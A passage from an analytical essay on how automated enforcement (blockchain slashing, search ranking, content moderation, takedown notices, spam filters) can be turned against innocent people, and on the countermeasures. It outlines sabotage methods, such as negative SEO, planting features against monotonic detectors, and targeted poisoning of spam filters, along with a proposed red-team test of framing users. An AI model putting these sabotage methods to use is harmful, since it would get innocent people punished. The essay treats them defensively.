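An operator can go further and punish only attributable faults, those whose evidence only the accused could have produced. The best-developed example is Casper, a blockchain design that *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (Buterin and Griffith, 2017) proposed for Ethereum. Validators vote on which version of the shared record is correct, and each signs its votes with a secret key. Each vote names a source checkpoint s and a later target checkpoint t, with their heights h(s) and h(t), which are their positions in the record.

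A validator loses its entire deposit if it signs two different votes for which either

h(t₁) = h(t₂)

or

h(s₁) < h(s₂) < h(t₂) < h(t₁)

A validator violates the protocol if it votes twice for the same height, or if one of its votes lies entirely inside the span of another. The two signed votes are all the evidence needed, and anyone can submit them for a small finder's fee. The submitter doesn't have to be honest, because nobody can forge the second vote without the validator's key.

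The rules protect the record because it takes votes from two thirds of all deposits to make a checkpoint final. If two rival checkpoints at the same height both get that many votes, the overlap must be at least

2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3

so validators with a third of all deposits have signed contradictory votes and will lose their money. The second rule extends this to rival checkpoints at different heights.

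A missing vote is harder to punish because the record looks the same whether a validator stayed silent or others suppressed its vote, as with the silenced validators Buterin describes. *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors* calls this problem "speaker–listener equivalence".

Casper gradually penalizes validators that don't vote. A validator loses a small fraction of its deposit for each voting period it misses. If validators with 40% of the deposits disappear, the remaining 60% can't make up two thirds of the total until the missing deposits have shrunk by a quarter, from 40% to 30% of the original total. This "inactivity leak" lets the system resume, but a validator whose votes others suppressed loses money too.

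*Accountable Liveness* (2025) describes a method that can identify the validators responsible for a stall if most validators are honest and the network delivers messages on time more than half of the time. Validators cast extra votes about whether the system is making progress. *SoK* (2026), a survey of related designs, explains that if a transaction is still unconfirmed after a set deadline, the protocol looks back over a fixed number of recent rounds. Because most of those rounds ran on time, the protocol can tell which votes each validator owed and didn't send. No protocol with the usual safety guarantees can do this if the network is late more often than not or if most validators are dishonest. Contradictory votes, by contrast, are proof of misconduct however slow the network is and however many validators are dishonest, according to the researchers' summary in a16z crypto's *'Accountable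 liveness'*.

Ethereum has penalised very few validators in this way. Totals from Rated, a site that tracks these penalties, add up to 573 in the network's history, among hundreds of thousands of validators. Some of those penalties were for honest mistakes. In September 2025 the company Ankr accidentally ran the same keys on two systems during maintenance. The systems signed conflicting votes, and the network penalised 39 validators, according to SSV Network (2025).

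Ankr caused its penalties by mistake, but a thief with a copy of its keys could have caused the same penalties deliberately. Ethereum separates the key that signs votes from the one that withdraws the deposit. Someone who steals only the signing key can't take the money but can destroy some of it, which is enough for extortion. An attributable fault therefore proves which key signed, but not who used it. Casper makes no exception for stolen keys, so a guilty validator can't escape a penalty by claiming theft, but a validator whose key really was stolen would be penalized too.

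The larger drawback is that very few violations leave signed evidence, so a platform that required it would ban almost nobody. A weaker version of the idea, punishing people for what they do and not for what happens to them, can be used more widely. For example, a bank could act against customers who spend a disputed deposit but not against those who only receive one. This would protect most of the people whom strangers pay in order to get their accounts frozen, but a money launderer could leave the deposit untouched until the bank stopped watching.

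### Ignoring the feature instead of punishing it

Google ranks web pages partly by the links they get from other sites, so site owners began to buy links or set up link farms. In April 2012 Google introduced Penguin, software that lowered a whole site's ranking if too many of the links to it looked like spam. A rival could then try to sabotage a healthy site by pointing bad links at it, as Schneier had described three years earlier. Search marketers call this "negative SEO" (search engine optimisation). In The Drum's *Google Ranking Algorithm* (2016), one marketer said that pointing 100,000 spam links at a competitor could have worked under the first version of Penguin.

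In October 2012 Google launched a "disavow" tool that let site owners upload a list of bad links and ask Google to disregard them. This gave victims a way to refuse what a stranger sends, which bank account holders lack. But the owner had to notice the links first, and a rival could add new ones faster than the owner could list them. Recovery was also slow, because a demoted site generally had to wait until Google next ran Penguin. Almost two years passed between the runs of October 2014 and September 2016.

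Google released a new version of Penguin on 23 September 2016, according to TechWyse's *Penguin 4.0*. It ran continuously and mostly ignored spam links instead of demoting the site they pointed to, so buying 100,000 links to hurt a competitor was now mostly a waste of money. Search Engine Land's *Google Penguin doesn’t penalize for bad links* quotes Gary Illyes of Google as saying the company had "managed to devalue spam instead of demoting".

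It is unclear how much sabotage there was to prevent. Illyes asked for examples of sites that rivals' links had hurt and said he had seen none, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Not Concerned With Negative SEO With New Penguin 4.0* (2016). Search Engine Land's *A Penguin's Tale* argued that the attack must have worked, because otherwise nobody would need a disavowal tool. That doesn't quite follow, since the tool also served owners who wanted to clean up bad links they had bought themselves. But Google's help pages once said that there was "almost nothing" a competitor could do to harm a site's ranking, which implies that some harm was possible.

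The change also left gaps. Google's staff could still penalise a site by hand for its links. Marie Haynes, a search consultant, reported that Illyes said Penguin might discount all of a site's links, including the good ones, if it classed the owner as trying to manipulate it. If so, a convincing saboteur could still do damage. Google's John Mueller later said that an ordinary small business didn't need the tool, but that it was useful for owners who knew somebody had done "shady things with links" on their behalf (Search Engine Roundtable's *Google*).

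Ignoring spam links removes a deterrent as well. Suppose that a spammer pays c for links, that Google misses them with probability q, and that the spammer then gains G. If Google catches them, a penalty costs the spammer L. The expected profit is

q × G − (1 − q) × L − c

Suppose spam links cost $100 (c) and have a 20% chance (q) of escaping detection. If they escape, the spammer gains $1,000 (G), and if Google catches them, the penalty costs the spammer $2,000 (L). The spammer then expects to lose $1,500. If Google only ignores the links it catches, L is zero and the spammer expects to make $100. A saboteur could inflict the same penalty on a competitor, so Google couldn't remove that risk without also removing the deterrent to spammers. Some marketers worried at the time that faster updates without penalties would let spammers test new tricks more quickly.

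Marketplaces and advertising networks can use the same approach. Amazon could delete suspicious positive reviews without suspending the seller, and Google could refund the advertiser for worthless clicks without closing the publisher's account. Both companies already do this in many cases. The approach works for features that are harmful only because the operator counts them, such as links, ratings and clicks. It doesn't work for a picture of child abuse, which does harm whether or not a platform counts it against anybody, or for an approaching missile, which an army can't ignore.

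### Smaller, slower and reversible sanctions

An operator that has to act can still limit the harm from a mistake. Ethereum's current penalties are much gentler than those in the original Casper paper. One validator in the September 2025 incident lost 0.3 ether, then about $1,300, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing*. That was around 1% of a standard deposit, so someone who steals one key can't do much damage with it. The penalty rises steeply if many validators break the rules at about the same time, because a single contradictory vote can't threaten the network and is probably an accident, while a third of all validators doing it together would be an attack.

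Email has long used temporary refusals. In greylisting, a server temporarily rejects mail from an unfamiliar sender. A genuine mail server tries again later, and the delay gives the receiver time to decide whether to trust it. Gondwana and colleagues point out that this can delay legitimate mail for an unpredictable time. Gmail also introduced its authentication rules in stages. According to GASA's *Google's Latest Gmail Updates Aim to Enhance Email Security and Combat Scams*, it first returned temporary errors for a small share of noncompliant messages and began rejecting mail later. A company with a misconfigured server could therefore find the fault before losing much mail.

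Waiting is worthwhile if it saves innocent people more than it costs everybody else. Let w be the share of flagged accounts that are innocent, L the loss that each of them avoids by being able to answer first, h the harm that a real violator does per day, and D the delay in days. Delay pays when

w × L > (1 − w) × h × D

Suppose one flagged account in 20 is innocent, a wrongful ban costs $1,000, and the delay lasts five days. The delay then pays if a real violator does less than about $10.50 of harm a day. That might be true of someone who reposts film clips, but not of a fraudster who is emptying a pensioner's bank account.

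Delay is also dangerous when harmful software is spreading, when someone is making credible threats, or when an intruder is using a stolen account to deceive the owner's friends. The choice is particularly bad with weapons, because firing too soon can't be undone and waiting may get the defenders killed. A gun that stops after one shot and waits for instructions might have saved most of the villagers in Kwik's story, but it leaves its own side exposed if the attack is real.

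One way to blunt steering is to take a small, reversible step at once and a permanent one later. When its software flagged a picture, Discord meant to block only uploads until a person had looked at it. Banks can hold only the disputed sum, as under South Korea's simpler review. Casper delays the exit instead of the punishment. A validator who leaves must wait about four months for the deposit, so the network has time to examine the evidence and still collect the penalty. This works only if the evidence arrives before the validator gets the deposit back. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (2024) finds in a formal analysis that such penalties fail in their purpose if messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive.

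Gradual sanctions don't always slow an attacker down. If a platform closes an account after three strikes, the attacker has to plant three triggers instead of one, which may take only a few minutes more. Short suspensions can also be useful to an extortionist, who only needs the victim to be desperate for a few days.

### People who can overrule the system

When the pandemic began in spring 2020, YouTube sent many of its reviewers home and let software remove more videos without a human check, accepting that this would mean more mistakes. Removals rose from about 6 million in the first quarter to more than 11 million in the second. Appeals nearly doubled to about 325,000, and YouTube reinstated the video in half of them, up from a quarter before.

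Reviewers evidently correct many automated decisions on appeal, but few people appeal. Those 325,000 appeals covered less than 3% of the videos removed. Their success rate can't be applied to the other removals, because people who know they are innocent are probably more likely to appeal. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote in January 2025 that the company estimated one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes.

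Human reviewers can also agree with a machine too readily. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with an automated assistant that was usually right. When the other instruments showed its recommendation to be wrong, the students still followed it about two thirds of the time. They were not professional pilots, and content reviewers do different work, but the result is a reason to show reviewers the evidence before the system's verdict.

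The evidence a reviewer can see matters even more. A reviewer can tell at once that a picture of a chessboard isn't child abuse, but will confirm the ban if an intruder has posted real abuse material from somebody's account. Review is therefore a good defence against pictures altered to fool a classifier, but a poor one against identity forgery unless the reviewer also has evidence about the person, such as records of who logged in, from where, and when the password changed.

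Appeals may not reach a person. On 24 September 2026 Jasmine Ault, a Toronto marketing worker, found that Meta had closed her Instagram accounts and a Facebook profile she had kept for 20 years. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), drawing on reports by The Canadian Press and CBC News, says her appeal was closed within minutes and she could not file another. Meta never told her which rule she had broken on Facebook. She then paid US$14.99 for a subscription she believed included human support, but got another chatbot, which closed her ticket.

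Ault suspects that somebody tried to hack her account, because she found suspicious login attempts and Meta's records linked her phone number to a person in India. Nobody outside Meta has established what happened. If she is right, someone with access to those records might have seen within minutes that the account had been under attack.

An automated appeal can help, but only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first check. If a system wrongly bans 1% of accounts and an independent check repeats 10% of those mistakes, one account in 1,000 remains wrongly banned. If the appeal runs the same model on the same picture, it will repeat nearly all of them. The EU's Digital Services Act requires larger platforms to have qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints and forbids them to rely only on automation. A reviewer who approves hundreds of decisions an hour may meet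 that requirement without catching many mistakes.

Real review costs money and exposes reviewers to horrible pictures. Guilty users appeal too, and some will persuade reviewers to reinstate them. Thieves can also abuse an appeals channel by tricking a support agent with the power to restore accounts into handing one over. Hackers did something similar with Instagram's support chatbot in May 2026. Stricter identity checks would stop more thieves, but they would also keep out some owners whose email addresses and phone numbers the thief has already changed.

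### Making accusers answerable

In 1997, the spammer Craig Nowak forged the flowers.com domain. Its owners, Tracy LaQuey Parker and Patrick Parker, received thousands of bounces and angry replies to messages they had never sent. They sued, and the court apparently ordered Nowak to pay $13,000 in damages, according to Spam Resource's *Spam History* (2024).

Under section 512(f) of American copyright law, anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a takedown notice is liable for the damage it causes, including legal fees. The word "knowingly" makes the penalty hard to use. In 2007 Universal Music had YouTube remove a 29-second video of Stephanie Lenz's young son dancing to a Prince song, and Lenz sued. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that a copyright holder must consider whether a use is lawful before sending a notice, but that an honest belief that the use is unlawful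 is enough to avoid liability, even if the belief is unreasonable. The case settled in 2018, eleven years after Lenz sued.

Successful claims under section 512(f) are few and mostly involve flagrant conduct or defendants who don't turn up in court. Faulty notices are far more common. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a sample from more than 108 million requests, nearly all sent to Google Search. About 4% named material that plainly didn't match the copyright owner's work, and more than a quarter raised other questions about their validity. Most of those faults probably came from careless software, not malice, so section 512(f) would not apply to them.

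How well a penalty deters malicious accusers depends on both its size and their chance of having to pay it. If one false notice in 10,000 led to a judgment of $25,000, the amount in YouTube's *Minecraft* settlement, each notice would cost the accuser an average of $2.50. Extortionists who ask for $50 or more could easily afford that. Accusers who use false names or live abroad, as in Google's case against the two men in Vietnam, are also less likely to be caught.

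Article 23 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to stop processing notices, for a reasonable time and after a warning, from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones. No lawsuit is needed. The platform must consider the number of unfounded notices, their share of the total, the seriousness of the abuse and, where possible, the person's intent. This could stop a clumsy campaign run from a few accounts. However, one carefully forged notice can't trigger it, however damaging, and someone who uses a new name each time never builds up a record. The article also covers people who file too many unfounded complaints against a platform's decisions, which could include an innocent user who keeps appealing a ban that looks obviously correct.

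A system that punishes false accusers is also an enforcement system, so a third party can turn it on someone else. Bungie's impersonator sent bad notices that appeared to come from Bungie. If the platform had automatically suspended the apparent sender, Bungie would have lost its ability to report real copying, an outcome an infringer might want. A platform therefore has to know who sent a notice before it punishes anyone for a false one.

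Checking identity in advance may prevent more abuse than penalizing it afterwards. YouTube's public web form attracts a far higher rate of abuse than its tools for selected rights holders, although those companies would probably have behaved better anyway. Checks and penalties also burden honest people. Someone reporting threats from a former partner may be afraid to give a name, and a small photographer may be afraid to file a notice if a mistake could lead to a lawsuit. Section 512(f) penalizes only deliberate falsehoods, and the best argument for keeping it that weak is that it protects people who make honest mistakes.

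### Training and testing against false alarms

Makers of detection models usually worry about misses. Some of their remedies make false alarms easier to cause. Malware authors, for example, often hide malicious code among harmless-looking material, which lowers a detector's score. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues proposed a cure in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018). In their detector, adding a feature to a file can never lower its score:

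f(x + added features) ≥ f(x)

When harmless content can't offset suspicious features, an evader gains nothing by padding a virus with innocent text. But the same property helps a saboteur who plants suspicious features in someone else's harmless file, because the saboteur knows that nothing already in the file will offset them.

It is possible to train against both. In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly searches for small changes that fool the model and trains it on the results. A version that counts both kinds of error would choose the model's settings to minimise

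(worst loss on altered violations) + λ × (worst loss on altered innocent inputs)

averaged over the training examples, where λ sets how much the operator cares about false alarms. The changes allowed in the two terms should differ. A virus has to keep working after its author alters it, while a saboteur may be able to change almost anything in a file as long as the victim still accepts it.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry and colleagues raised an image classifier's accuracy under a strong attack from almost nothing to about 46%, but its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 95% to 87%. Methods have improved since then, but a loss of a few points would still mean many extra mistakes on a platform that checks billions of pictures. The training also covers only the kinds of alteration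 the developer anticipated, and it can't help when the planted trigger is real contraband.

Poisoning needs a separate test, because the attacker corrupts the training itself. Nelson and colleagues tried one on the spam filter they had made useless. Before accepting a new training message, they measured whether it made the filter worse at classifying a set of known emails. This protected the operator from their broad attack, catching every attack message and rejecting no others. It didn't protect the intended victim of their focused attack, which blocks one particular future email, because that email wasn't in the test set and the filter's overall performance hardly changed.

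Published tests of false alarms mostly use ordinary traffic. Anthropic reported in 2025, for example, that a new filter against dangerous requests increased refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points. That figure helps show how much the filter will annoy people by accident, but it doesn't measure how easily somebody could make it refuse a chosen person's requests. To measure that, an operator could give testers a fixed budget and some volunteers' accounts, and ask them to get those accounts punished. The operator could then compare how much it costs to frame a user before and after each design change. Attackers could also use the testers' notes, so the operator would have to guard them closely and publish only the totals.

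### The measures compared

Punishing only attributable faults makes evasion easiest, because most violations leave no signed evidence. Ignoring a suspicious feature also helps evaders, who can keep trying without risking a penalty, and delaying enforcement gives them time to finish. Authentication mostly hinders both evaders and saboteurs, since both tend to forge addresses.

| Measure | Against planting | Against identity forgery | Against poisoning | Main cost | Easier to evade? |
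|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticate the signal | Little help | Strong, unless the attacker steals a key or replays a genuine signal | Some help, if only known sources supply training data | Slow adoption; some honest signals fail the check | No |
| Punish only attributable faults | Strong | Strong, unless the attacker steals a key | Strong, if the rule is fixed and learns nothing | Few violations qualify | Yes, greatly |
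| Ignore the feature | Strong, if the feature is harmless once ignored | Strong, on the same condition | Limits the victim's loss | No deterrent | Yes |
| Smaller, slower, reversible sanctions | Limit the victim's loss | Limit the victim's loss | Limit the victim's loss | Real violators have more time | Yes |
| Human review and appeal | Good if the content is visibly innocent | Good only with evidence about who acted | Good against obvious errors | Staff, time and a channel that impostors can abuse | Slightly |
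| Answerable accusers | Some help against false reports | Weak if accusers can use false names | Little help | Deters some honest reports | Yes, if fewer people report |
| Training and testing for false alarms | Some help against altered inputs | Little help | Some help, but weak against attacks on one victim | Accuracy and computing time | Sometimes |
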